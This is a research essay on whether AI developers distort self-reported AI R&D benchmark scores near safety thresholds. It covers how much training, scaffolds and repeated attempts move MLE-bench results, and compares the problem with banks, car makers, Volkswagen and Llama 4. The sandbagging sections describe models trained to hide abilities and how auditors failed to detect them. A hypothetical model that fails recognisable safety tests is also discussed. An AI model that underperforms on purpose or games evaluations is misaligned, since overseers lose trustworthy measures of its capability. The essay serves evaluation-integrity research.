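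This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI changed its tests in July to keep its models below the threshold. If that was the aim, the change kept them below it for about four months. The simple model also predicts this decision when crossing the threshold places little burden on the developer. The new rating had some effect on OpenAI's safety work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a part of the card that deals with how self-improvement could lead to severe harm. In September, OpenAI had done this kind of threat modelling only for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

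OpenAI does not seem to have used the rating to sell the model. The section headings of the launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cover office work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price. None is about AI research, although the GPT-5.6 launch page had a table of self-improvement scores. OpenAI may advertise this ability only while it is below the threshold, but it is at least as likely that the company had learned that its business customers care little about it.

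### How well the simple model fits

The burden of crossing a threshold seems to influence developers' rules more than their scores. Anthropic accepted the ASL-3 duties, which were demanding but possible to meet, and withdrew the AI R&D-5 duties, which it considered impossible to meet without a pause. Karnofsky similarly wrote that commitments work best if they are ambitious but achievable. Of the behaviours the model predicts, changing the rules before an expected crossing has the best evidence, because the people responsible publicly explained their reasons.

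None of these cases shows a developer deliberately running weak tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because the clearest sign would be a score just under a known threshold, and OpenAI did not publish the threshold for its debugging test. At Anthropic, the pressure could more plausibly have led the company to argue a result away. Its verdicts on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 depended on judgement, and it resolved the doubt in favour of "not crossed", although it had treated similar doubt in biology as a reason to act. The formal verdicts may exaggerate this contrast, since Anthropic says it adopted the relevant safeguards whenever a model was clearly near a threshold but had not definitely passed it.

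There is also no sign that developers train less to stay below an AI R&D threshold. On OpenAI's debugging test, scores rose from 50 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 68.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.05 for GPT-6 Astra. The model predicts this when the skill is valuable to the developer's own research, and OpenAI has said openly that it wants the skill for that reason.

The simple model explains the Critical rating in cybersecurity least well. Crossing the threshold was burdensome and the evidence was debatable, so a developer that cared only about sales and duties would have argued for a lower rating. The model can explain the decision only if it includes a large penalty for being wrong. Fudenberg and Koh's model explains it more naturally because it assumes that the danger itself harms the developer, whatever its safety framework requires. A rogue hacking agent would hurt OpenAI directly and soon. The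 harm from faster AI research is more gradual and falls on everyone, so a developer has less reason of its own to be cautious about it. OpenAI's next threshold for self-improvement is Critical, and crossing it would oblige the company to halt development.

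## How far training and test conditions can move a score

Controlled experiments, unlike the decisions of Anthropic and OpenAI, show how far either company could have moved a score if it had tried, at least on MLE-bench and similar tests. Most of the recent experiments use MLE-bench Lite, the 22 least complex of the benchmark's 75 competitions. Each competition is worth about 4.5 percentage points, so a gain of nine points means medals in two more competitions.

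### Training on similar tasks

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. The team started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. They trained it first on examples of general coding and tool use, then on recordings of two stronger models working on ML engineering and scientific problems. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model attempted ML engineering tasks itself, and the training favoured decisions that led to good results. The specialised problems came from 154 old Kaggle competitions that the team converted into exercises, another 134 from the public collection MLE-Dojo, and 164 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The team removed any competition that is also in MLE-bench.

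The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 37.9 per cent to 47.0 after the first stage, 62.1 after the second and 72.7 after the third. The number of medals rose from about 8 to 16. Du and colleagues averaged three runs at each stage, and the total gain is almost six times its standard error, so luck is not a plausible explanation. GPT-5.5 also scored 72.7 per cent in a single run with the same scaffold.

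About a quarter of the gain came from the general coding stage, which had nothing to do with Kaggle. The rest came from targeted training, and the last stage closely followed the benchmark's scoring, which counts medals, without using its questions. Each time the model finished an experiment, the training software gave one reward to all the decisions since the previous experiment. A crash caused by the model earned −1, a valid solution without a medal −0.4, a bronze or silver 1, and a gold 2. The software then added 0.2 if the solution was better than the last one and subtracted 0.2 if it was worse. An improved solution therefore earned 1.2 if it was still at silver and −0.2 if it still fell short of bronze.

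A second team started from the same Qwen model and used a different method. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training on four operations: drafting a program, improving it, debugging it and combining two programs into one. The team built a pool of 5,758 tasks and left out Kaggle competitions that overlap with MLE-bench. The paper reports that training raised the model's score from 39.4 to 60.6 per cent with the scaffold held fixed, and an older Qwen model's score from 34.8 to 53.0 per cent. The pool was more than ten times as large as Du and colleagues', but the gain was smaller. Differences in hardware and scaffolds prevent a fair comparison, but a developer evidently doesn't need thousands of tasks to raise a score.

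Reinforcement learning for ML engineering is slow because each attempt may involve training a model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut the average run from 196 seconds to 14 by using 848 invented tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each. The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 13.6 to 22.7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 13.6 to 27.3 per cent for one with 30 billion. The team, who work at Meta, describe the first gain as a relative improvement of 66.9 per cent, which makes a rise from three medals to five sound larger. Each figure seems to come from a single pass through 22 competitions, so one lucky medal would add about 4.5 percentage points.

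Zhou and colleagues generated the 848 training tasks from 60 MLE-bench tasks, made up of the 53 outside the Lite set and seven that the benchmark provides for development. A language model kept each task's underlying structure but changed its subject, so sorting pictures of animals might become grading road damage. The team then tested only on the 22 Lite competitions, which it had not used to generate training tasks. A less careful developer could train on the same data and report a score on all 75 competitions. The training data would then contain reworked versions of 53 of the test tasks, but a search for copied text would probably find nothing.

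Developers can also easily cause ordinary contamination by accident. *AceGRPO* (2026), another study of reinforcement learning for ML engineering, took its training tasks from MLE-Dojo, a public collection, and removed 68 that were also in MLE-bench, leaving only 134. A developer that used MLE-Dojo without this check would have trained on most of the benchmark.

Training openly on the benchmark is also cheap. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes training a small model separately on individual MLE-bench tasks, which generally took one to three days per task on eight A100 processors. At two days each, all 75 tasks would need 28,800 processor-hours. That would cost about $58,000 at a hypothetical $2 an hour, which would not deter a company that wanted to cheat. The study tested whether a small model can learn from its own attempts, and it does not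 present the results as ordinary benchmark scores.

### How much of the gain carries over

In the simple model, the part of a training gain that carries over to other ML work is true capability, and only the remainder inflates the score. In one of several tests of this, Du and colleagues replaced their own scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool. The trained model won medals in 69.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 42.4 per cent for the original, so most of the gain did not depend on the scaffold used in training.

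In a less familiar task, the models each wrote a scaffold to help a much weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. They could test their ideas only on problems from 2025. On problems from three other years, GPT-4.1 nano answered 20.0 per cent correctly with the plain starting scaffold, 23.3 per cent with the original Qwen model's scaffold, and 43.7 per cent with MLExpert's. This is good evidence of a broader skill, since designing a scaffold is quite unlike entering a Kaggle competition. However, each model contributed only one scaffold, so luck in the search could account for some of the difference.

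The team also used 12 tasks from MLS-Bench-Lite, in which the model improves one component of a fixed research pipeline, such as the rule for grouping similar data points. MLExpert averaged 0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.322 for the original model. It did better on ten tasks, but four of those accounted for 87 per cent of the total gain, and the other eight tasks improved by an average of only 0.02. The largest gain was on a task that involved working out which variables cause which, where the original model had scored 0.

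MLExpert also improved on NatureBench Lite, a set of ten tasks based on published scientific results. It matched the published result on seven tasks, up from four before training. This is weaker evidence of transfer because the training included tasks built in the same way from other papers. GPT-5.5, with a different scaffold, matched all ten. Two models with the same medal rate can therefore differ on other work, though ten tasks are too few to estimate by how much.

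Zhou and colleagues found that gains transferred less consistently. Their 30-billion-parameter model doubled its medal rate with the scaffold used in training, but its rate with AIDE stayed at 13.6 per cent. On 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo, the model's average standing against human entrants rose from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100 with MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, and from 26.0 to 28.7 with AIDE. A 14-billion-parameter model barely improved on MLE-Dojo with AIDE, from 37.7 to 37.9.

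The same study shows how a gain on one benchmark can mislead readers about a model's engineering ability. For comparison, the team trained the 30-billion-parameter model to imitate recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on the 60 original tasks. Its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 13.6 to 22.7 per cent. (One sentence of the paper gives the new rate as 13.6, but the detailed results and the headline comparison both use 22.7.) On MLE-Dojo, with that collection's own scaffold, the model's standing fell from 29.1 to 7.3, mainly because the share of tasks with a valid submission dropped from 71.0 to 17.7 per cent.

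In all these transfer tests, the model still has a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents failed mostly at judging which experiments were worth running and when to stop, and a better medal rate is weak evidence of better judgment. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench would probably be able to carry out many open-ended ML tasks. That was a reasonable guess about models without special training, but the inference is much less secure now that a small open model solves nearly three quarters of the Lite set after half a year of targeted training by outside teams.

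### Attempts, time and scaffolds

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model. The most systematic tests of this are still those in the original MLE-bench paper, although its models date from 2024 and scored low. Eight attempts per competition doubled o1-preview's medal rate. With six attempts, the weaker GPT-4o reached 17.0 per cent, which matched o1-preview's score with one attempt.

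Extra time helped less, raising GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent when Chan and colleagues gave it 100 hours instead of 24. The model won many of its medals in the first few hours, and the count sometimes fell later because AIDE is not very good at picking its best solution. Extra hardware made no clear difference. The medal rate was 9.1 per cent with no graphics processor, 8.7 with one and 10.2 with two, and these differences were within the margin of error. In the logs the team read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second processor.

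They also looked for contamination. They rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them harder for the model to recognise, and GPT-4o won medals in 8.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.5 per cent for the originals. In a second test, they measured how familiar the model was with each competition's web page and most popular discussion posts, using the average probability it gave to each successive piece of text. Greater familiarity was not associated with better results.

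These tests make large-scale memorisation unlikely for GPT-4o, but they could have missed a smaller effect. The first comparison is uncertain by about two points in either direction, which is a quarter of the model's score. Chan and colleagues also do not guarantee the same for later models, and they had seen an early version of GPT-4 reproduce rows from a well-known Kaggle dataset about the *Titanic*. Rewriting a description would not help much against a model that has learned which methods win at a given type of problem.

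Scaffolds still matter for newer models. *MLE-STAR* (2025) introduced a scaffold that raised the medal rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 25.8 per cent with AIDE to 43.9 per cent. In *Frontis-MA1*, MiniMax M3 won medals in 54.5 per cent of attempts with OpenAI's Codex tool and 65.2 per cent with the Frontis team's best scaffold. The trained Frontis model scored 53.0, 60.6 and 71.2 per cent with three scaffolds on the same budget for running experiments. The best of the three also supplied advice that the team had distilled from other public competitions, so part of its advantage came from knowledge rather than better organisation.

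It isn't always clear which scaffold is stronger. With Claude Code, the model GLM-5.2 won medals in 59.1 per cent of attempts and beat 79 per cent of human entrants on average. With the Frontis team's standard scaffold, it won medals slightly more often (62.1 per cent) but beat only 71 per cent of the humans. Changing the scaffold can also reverse the ranking of two models. Du and colleagues found that the small model Nex-N2.5-mini beat the original Qwen by nine points with their scaffold and lost to it by six with Claude Code. Those gaps are not much larger than the noise, but they show that a developer could often defend more than one choice of scaffold.

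### Scoring low on purpose

Research on lowering scores has mostly dealt with models that hide their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by van der Weij and colleagues as showing that models can adjust their performance to resemble less capable systems. Such a model can do badly on chosen tests while keeping its other skills. A developer could in principle exploit this, which would be developer sandbagging even though the weakness would appear to be the model's own.

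Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied how easily testers could recover hidden abilities. A password-locked model shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password, so researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability. On a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred examples. Restoring one hidden ability could also restore others.

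Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training a model on examples may not bring out a hidden ability that exceeds the ability of the people writing them. That could become a problem for AI research, where a threshold might concern work that few people can do. ML engineering tests are easier in one respect, because a program can score a solution that nobody on the testing team could have written. When the researchers had no good examples but could tell good answers from bad ones, reinforcement learning still recovered hidden abilities in many cases.

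Detecting a model that underperforms has proved harder than restoring its performance. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, of which two hid an ability and three were honest but had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. The other team had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine internal activity. It missed one of the two models that hid an ability and wrongly flagged all three honest ones, so it judged only one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

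Training on a single correct example from the test in question restored full performance in every model that had been hiding it. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Examples from other tests did not work, so testers need to train on the kind of task where they suspect a problem.

The contest was small, with one team of testers and two deceptive models made from the same original model. The questions had clear answers, unlike a day-long engineering task. In an easier practice round, simple methods had mostly worked. Taylor and colleagues also note that they trained the models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and that this may be harder to detect than a model that reasons its way to the same behaviour. The malicious developer is the relevant case for the conflict between sales and safety duties. But such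 a developer would be unlikely to let outsiders train its model, and the testers would then lose their best method.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on tasks like those in the test before judging their capabilities, but the same practice inflates scores in launch material. The amount of training helps to show whether it revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. One example can hardly teach a model to do ML engineering, so a large jump in score after training on one suggests that the model already had the skill. Du and colleagues used 636 recordings and then reinforcement learning, which is enough to teach new skills.

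For safety purposes, the higher score may be the right one in both cases. The original Qwen model scored about 38 per cent on MLE-bench Lite when it came out in April 2026. By July one outside team had raised its score to 61 per cent, and by October another had reached 73 per cent. A safety assessment in April that reported only the first figure, though accurate about the model, would have understated what people could soon do with it. Developers that keep their models private can do the same training themselves.

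### Testing less thoroughly

A developer that wants a low score can use a general-purpose scaffold, allow one attempt and stop after a few hours, without training its model to fail. MiniMax M3 scores more than ten points lower with Codex than with the best scaffold in the comparison, and choosing Codex would not look like sabotage. Methods for detecting a deceptive model would find nothing, because the model is performing as well as it can under the test conditions.

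Developers can have honest reasons for testing less. One run through all 75 competitions at 24 hours each takes 1,800 hours of processor time, and eight runs take 14,400. In 2024, o1-preview used about 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per run. A safety team facing a release date may reasonably decide that one or two runs are enough.

More generous settings can also lower a score. Zhou and colleagues gradually raised the number of turns one of their models could take per task. Its medal rate rose up to a limit of 30 turns and then fell, because the record of earlier work no longer fitted into the model's working memory and the model began to repeat itself. A tester who set every limit to the maximum would have got a worse result than one who had tuned them. Strong elicitation takes skill and time as well as computing power, so a weak result could mean that the developer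 was hiding the model's abilities, saving money or unskilled at elicitation.

Outside testers who know the scaffold, the number of attempts and the time limit can try better settings. That would undo the effect of a poor scaffold, but it would not reveal abilities deliberately hidden inside the model.

### Which effects could cross a threshold

OpenAI published no threshold for its debugging test, so the gain from one release to the next is used here as a rough measure of how much an effect matters. GPT-6 Astra scored about 10 points higher on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol. A change in training or test conditions that moves a score by 10 points or more could therefore affect whether the score crosses a threshold as much as a new model would.

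| What changed | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points | At least 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages of MLExpert training, own scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B | 37.9 | 72.7 | 34.8 | Yes |
| The same training, tested with Claude Code | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.4 | 69.7 | 27.3 | Yes |
| Frontis training | Qwen3.6-35B | 39.4 | 60.6 | 21.2 | Yes |
| Frontis training | Qwen3-30B | 34.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 | Yes |
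| Training on synthetic tasks | Qwen3-30B | 13.6 | 27.3 | 13.6 | Yes |
| Training on synthetic tasks | Qwen3-8B | 13.6 | 22.7 | 9.1 | No |
| MLE-STAR scaffold instead of AIDE | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.8 | 43.9 | 18.1 | Yes |
| Best Frontis scaffold instead of Codex | MiniMax M3 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 10.6 | Yes |
| AIDE instead of the weakest scaffold | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 8.7 | 7.9 | No |
| Eight attempts instead of one | o1-preview | 16.9 | 34.1 | 17.2 | Yes |
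| 100 hours instead of 24 | GPT-4o | 8.7 | 11.8 | 3.1 | No |
| Original descriptions instead of disguised ones | GPT-4o | 8.4 | 8.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Deliberately hidden ability, other tests | Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | At least 10, by the contest's rules | Yes |

Targeted training has the largest effect, but scaffolds and repeated attempts also have effects large enough to matter. Time and contamination had small effects in 2024. However, GPT-4o's scores were so low that differences in points understate the change. It won about eleven times as many medals with the best scaffold as with the worst. These experiments don't show how the same change would affect a model that starts at 60 per cent. Models that already score near the maximum can lose more points than they can gain, so weak elicitation may affect their scores more than further training.

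If OpenAI's debugging test is as sensitive to scaffolds and repeated attempts as MLE-bench, a different set-up could have raised Astra's score above a threshold in the lower part of the possible range. But finding a bug in research code is a different task from those in MLE-bench, and nobody has published the same experiments for it.

These effects can add up. A developer that trained its model on Kaggle-style tasks, used the best scaffold and counted the best of eight attempts could publish a much higher score than one that started with the same model but skipped the training, used a general-purpose tool and allowed one attempt. Both could describe their result as the model's MLE-bench score. Readers could compare the two scores only if each came with a description of the training and test conditions.

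### What is known of developers' practice

The academic teams describe their training in some detail. Du and colleagues, for example, list the number of tasks, the models that produced the recordings, the competitions they removed and the settings for each training stage. A reader of a system card would need much the same information to judge how much of a commercial model's score comes from targeted training.

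Developers' published commitments cover elicitation better than training. OpenAI has promised to test with its strongest settings, and Anthropic has described removing benchmark questions from the Opus 4.5 training data, but neither statement includes how many research-like tasks a model was trained on. Zhou and colleagues' work shows that researchers at Meta know how to do this kind of training, but they used another company's Qwen models, so it is not evidence of how Meta trains its own.

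No known document shows a developer avoiding such training to stay below a threshold. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a company would have little reason to record the decision and outsiders would have trouble noticing that the training was missing. A stronger reason to doubt it is that avoiding the training would usually lose the company money. The first stage of Du and colleagues' training, which raised the medal rate by nine points on its own, consisted of general coding and tool use. Customers of coding agents pay for those skills, so a company that wanted to prevent the increase would have to sell a worse product.

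A developer that didn't train its model to code well would also lose the model's help with its own research, since its engineers use the same coding skill that customers buy. It could instead train the skill and hide it during safety tests, but it would need either a separate version of the model for the tests or a way to keep the skill available to everyone except the testers. Any customer who ran the benchmark could expose this arrangement.

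A developer would lose much less by leaving out only the Kaggle-style exercises, because few customers want Kaggle medals and the model would keep its general coding ability. Du and colleagues' later stages suggest that the developer would still lose something, because the specialised training also helped on the AIME task, which had little to do with Kaggle. The developer might accept that loss either to keep MLE-bench a fair test or to keep the score down, and the training data would look the same in both cases.

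## Evidence from other self-reported tests

AI developers have published too few AI R&D scores for statistics to show whether the developers distort them. Banks and car makers also test themselves under rules that tie money to the results, and economists have had enough data from both industries to measure how the rules affect the reported results.

### Banks that grade their own loans

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Reporting lower estimates reduced the capital the bank needed, much as reporting a lower benchmark score can reduce the obligations of an AI developer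 near a threshold.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied this incentive using loan records from the German central bank. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others in portfolios still awaiting approval. Banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates under the new rules affected capital requirements. The researchers could therefore compare different banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year.

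Banks reported default probabilities that were 22 to 29 per cent lower where the estimates affected their capital requirements. For a typical loan, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Differences between borrowers can't explain the gap, because a firm's chance of default does not depend on which bank is estimating it.

The estimates were least accurate for the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimated probability of default lowers the capital requirement most. In the group with the lowest reported risk, banks put the average probability of default at 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of the loans defaulted. For every €100 of unsecured lending in that group, the banks needed about €1.90 of capital, but they would have needed €6.10 at the actual default rate. Across all the model-based portfolios in the sample, the requirement would have risen by €34.7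 billion, or 76 per cent.

The €34.7 billion is weaker evidence of bias than the comparison within firms, because an honest forecaster can also underestimate defaults before a recession. But Behn and colleagues found the same pattern in every year up to 2012, including the recovery, and did not find it in the same banks' other loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. An AI company would be in a similar position if it planned its staffing on the assumption that a model could do a research engineer's work, but stated in its system card that the model could not.

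When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, its estimate of the loan's risk did not change significantly. The bias came mainly from loans granted after the reform. A sudden improvement in the ratings of old loans would have attracted supervisors' attention. Banks could not alter an approved model without permission, but some of its inputs depended on judgement, and a loan officer could leave out news that a customer was in trouble. This suggests examining the choices an AI developer makes when setting up a new test, since the developer is unlikely to rewrite an old result.

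Behn and colleagues consider other explanations, including supervisors who were too close to the banks, but think the most natural one is that banks exploited their discretion. Banks with less capital, which gained more from a low estimate, gave lower probabilities of default for the same firm. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found the same among banks that had lent jointly to one borrower. Estimates from banks with little capital were also less closely related to the price of the loan, so they seem to have contained less information.

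### Trading losses as a check

Defaults are rare and take time to appear, while a trading desk makes or loses money every day. Banks report a "value at risk" for their trading, usually the loss they should exceed on only one day in 100, and must hold capital in proportion to it. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should lose more than its reported figure about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky its trades are.

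Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches in 497 quarterly observations of 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 per bank per quarter, close to what accurate models would produce, but it was only 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

A bank whose capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more breaches during it, after the team allowed for lasting differences between banks and shocks that affected all of them. The team estimates that this corresponds to under-reporting risk by about 20 per cent. As a rough check, if daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that should report $100 million but reports $80 million will lose more than that on about 3.1 days in 100, or about twice a quarter instead of 0.63 times.

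Some banks may just have had bad models that failed in the crisis, when their capital was also running low. To separate this from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used the supervisors' penalty system. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in a green zone. With five to nine it enters a yellow zone, where it must defend its model and may have to hold more capital. Banks on course for the yellow zone averaged 2.48 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for banks just on the green side. The team argues that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at the line, but the incentive to under-report does, because a bank that expects extra scrutiny anyway has less to lose from further breaches. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a record of breaches is itself a sign of a worse model and the yellow group had only 24 observations.

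Counting breaches is a slow way to detect a bank that under-reports its risk. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, a bank that under-reports by 20 per cent in one quarter and reports accurately in the other three has roughly a one-in-three chance of leaving the green zone that year. The chance rises to about nine in ten if it under-reports all year. An accurate bank has about a one-in-nine chance, so even a year's count of breaches would not prove intent. A bank short of capital may risk a later penalty to get capital relief now, and an AI developer with a release date could make the same choice.

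Low capital was most strongly linked to breaches when the whole financial system was in trouble, so banks' reports were least reliable when supervisors most needed them to be accurate. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a bank with capital one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more breaches.

### Car makers at the cut-offs

In the United States, car makers run most fuel-economy tests themselves, following a government procedure, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeats some of them. The results can affect how much tax the makers owe. Under the Gas Guzzler Tax, a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon is exempt, but the maker owes $1,000 for each car rated at 22.4. For a company that sells 20,000 of those cars, another tenth of a mile per gallon would save $20 million. Fuel-economy labels also use whole numbers, so a tiny improvement can raise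 the figure buyers see by a full mile per gallon.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that official ratings bunch on the favourable side of these cut-offs. If car makers ignored the cut-offs, ratings slightly above and slightly below them would be about equally common. The simple model of AI thresholds predicts the same bunching in AI scores. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that car makers manipulate the ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment.

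A company can do this without reporting anything false. Lighter parts and tyres with less rolling resistance save fuel, so a car that reaches 22.5 mpg this way has earned its exemption. The closest AI equivalent is a developer that holds back targeted training when its model is near a threshold, since the model's score is also accurate. But the tax gives car makers a reason to improve the car slightly, while an AI R&D threshold gives a developer a reason to leave the model slightly worse.

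The same method would be hard to apply to AI. The government rates hundreds of car models a year against public cut-offs. Only a handful of models have published scores on OpenAI's current debugging test, and the company has not stated its indicative threshold for High.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen went much further than adjusting a car to meet a cut-off. Its diesel cars passed American laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, because their software recognised the test. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly changes when a car is on rollers. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

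In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken on the road with portable equipment in the exhaust. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a second Volkswagen 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the work, had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

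Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year, and recalled cars for a software update that did little. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its models for the following year. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the software. An AI model trained to fail recognisable safety tests would present the same problem, so testers would also need to measure its ability in another setting. But there is no evidence that any AI developer has done this, and Volkswagen's conduct is a poor guide to how often companies cheat, because it became famous for being extreme.

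### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

These companies wanted a low number for risk or emissions, or a rating just good enough to avoid a tax. AI leaderboards offer more direct evidence of the pressure to score as high as possible. On Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs, users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an experimental version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta had optimised that version for conversation, and it was not the version people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons with other models. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that its answers in these comparisons were longer, had more formatting and frequently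 used emoticons.

Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Meta left out that the result did not apply to the model it was releasing. This is similar to running a benchmark with a different scaffold or number of attempts than the product uses and reporting the score as the product's.

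LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts it in 32nd place. The drop exaggerates the model's weakness. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so the places aren't directly comparable, but neither puts the released version near second.

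### Private tests and public scores

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* described the episode as part of a wider pattern. The team combined records of two million contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main arena before the Llama 4 release. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025, and the team found none from academic laboratories. The lead researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, so they had an interest in the result, which they disclosed. Several of their co-authors were at universities.

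To see what a company could gain from private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models in between. A 17-point lead means winning about 52 per cent of contests, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. The gap was therefore ordinary noise, but a company allowed to publish only the better score would still benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

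Two pairs are too few to estimate the usual gain, which also depends on how the arena scores a model after the company chooses it. If the arena counted only new votes, the part of the model's lead that came from luck would disappear, but any advantage from picking the version that voters really prefer would remain.

The team also tested the effect of training on arena data. Developers collect such data whenever their models take part, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. The team trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of arena data in their training. The version with no arena data won 23.5 per cent of its contests against a Llama model on arena-style questions, the version with 30 per cent won 42.7 per cent, and the version with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three versions scored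 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* treats this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of one test, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A language model judged the answers, and MMLU measures factual knowledge, which practice at answering users' questions is unlikely to improve much. Some of the gain could be a real improvement in giving people answers they like. Fresh questions from people who don't visit the arena would have been a better check.

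LMArena said that the study contained factual errors. It also said that it invited all developers to submit models, and that one developer's choice to submit more did not make the process unfair to others. This addresses fairness between companies better than it addresses the selective reporting of scores. Even if every developer could test 27 variants, a customer who saw only the best score would still need to know about the other 26.

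### Why some misreporting lasted

The time it took to expose these practices ranged from about a week to several years, and some of them broke no rule.

| Case | What the organisation reported | Second measurement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bank loans | Probability of default | Other banks' estimates for the same firm, and later defaults | The bias lasted from the 2007 reform until at least 2012 |
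| Bank trading | Loss to exceed on one day in 100 | The bank's own daily results | Under-reporting recurred when capital was low |
| Fuel economy | Miles per gallon in a laboratory | Government repeats of some tests | Bunching at the cut-offs, often with accurate ratings |
| Volkswagen | Nitrogen oxides in a laboratory | University tests on the road | Admission in 2015, about seven years after sales began |
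| Llama 4 | Users' votes on a special version | Users' votes on the released version | Correction within about a week |

LMArena could correct the Llama 4 result quickly because Meta had released the model's weights and the arena could run the same test on the released model. Volkswagen's deception lasted until somebody measured the same exhaust gas under conditions the company had not anticipated. In both cases an outsider could obtain the product and had a reason to test it.

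The German banks' estimates could also be checked independently against actual defaults, but this required a lot of data. Among 100 loans with a reported default probability of 0.06 per cent, a supervisor would most likely see no defaults in a year even if the true rate were 0.53 per cent. Among 10,000, the supervisor would expect 53 instead of 6. The central bank had records on that scale, but researchers had to compare them across banks, and an early version of their study appeared only in 2014. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the later evidence, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant from them. They also favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital by the size of a bank's assets, regardless of the bank's own estimate of their risk. A simple rule is harder to manipulate, but it treats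 safe and dangerous loans alike, and models were introduced to avoid that.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI developers set their own AI R&D thresholds, while banks and car makers could lobby over their rules but not rewrite them. A company that can remove a threshold, as Anthropic did with AI R&D-4, has less need to distort a score. The bank studies may therefore overstate how much AI developers would misreport, and they offer little guidance on how often developers would change the rules instead.

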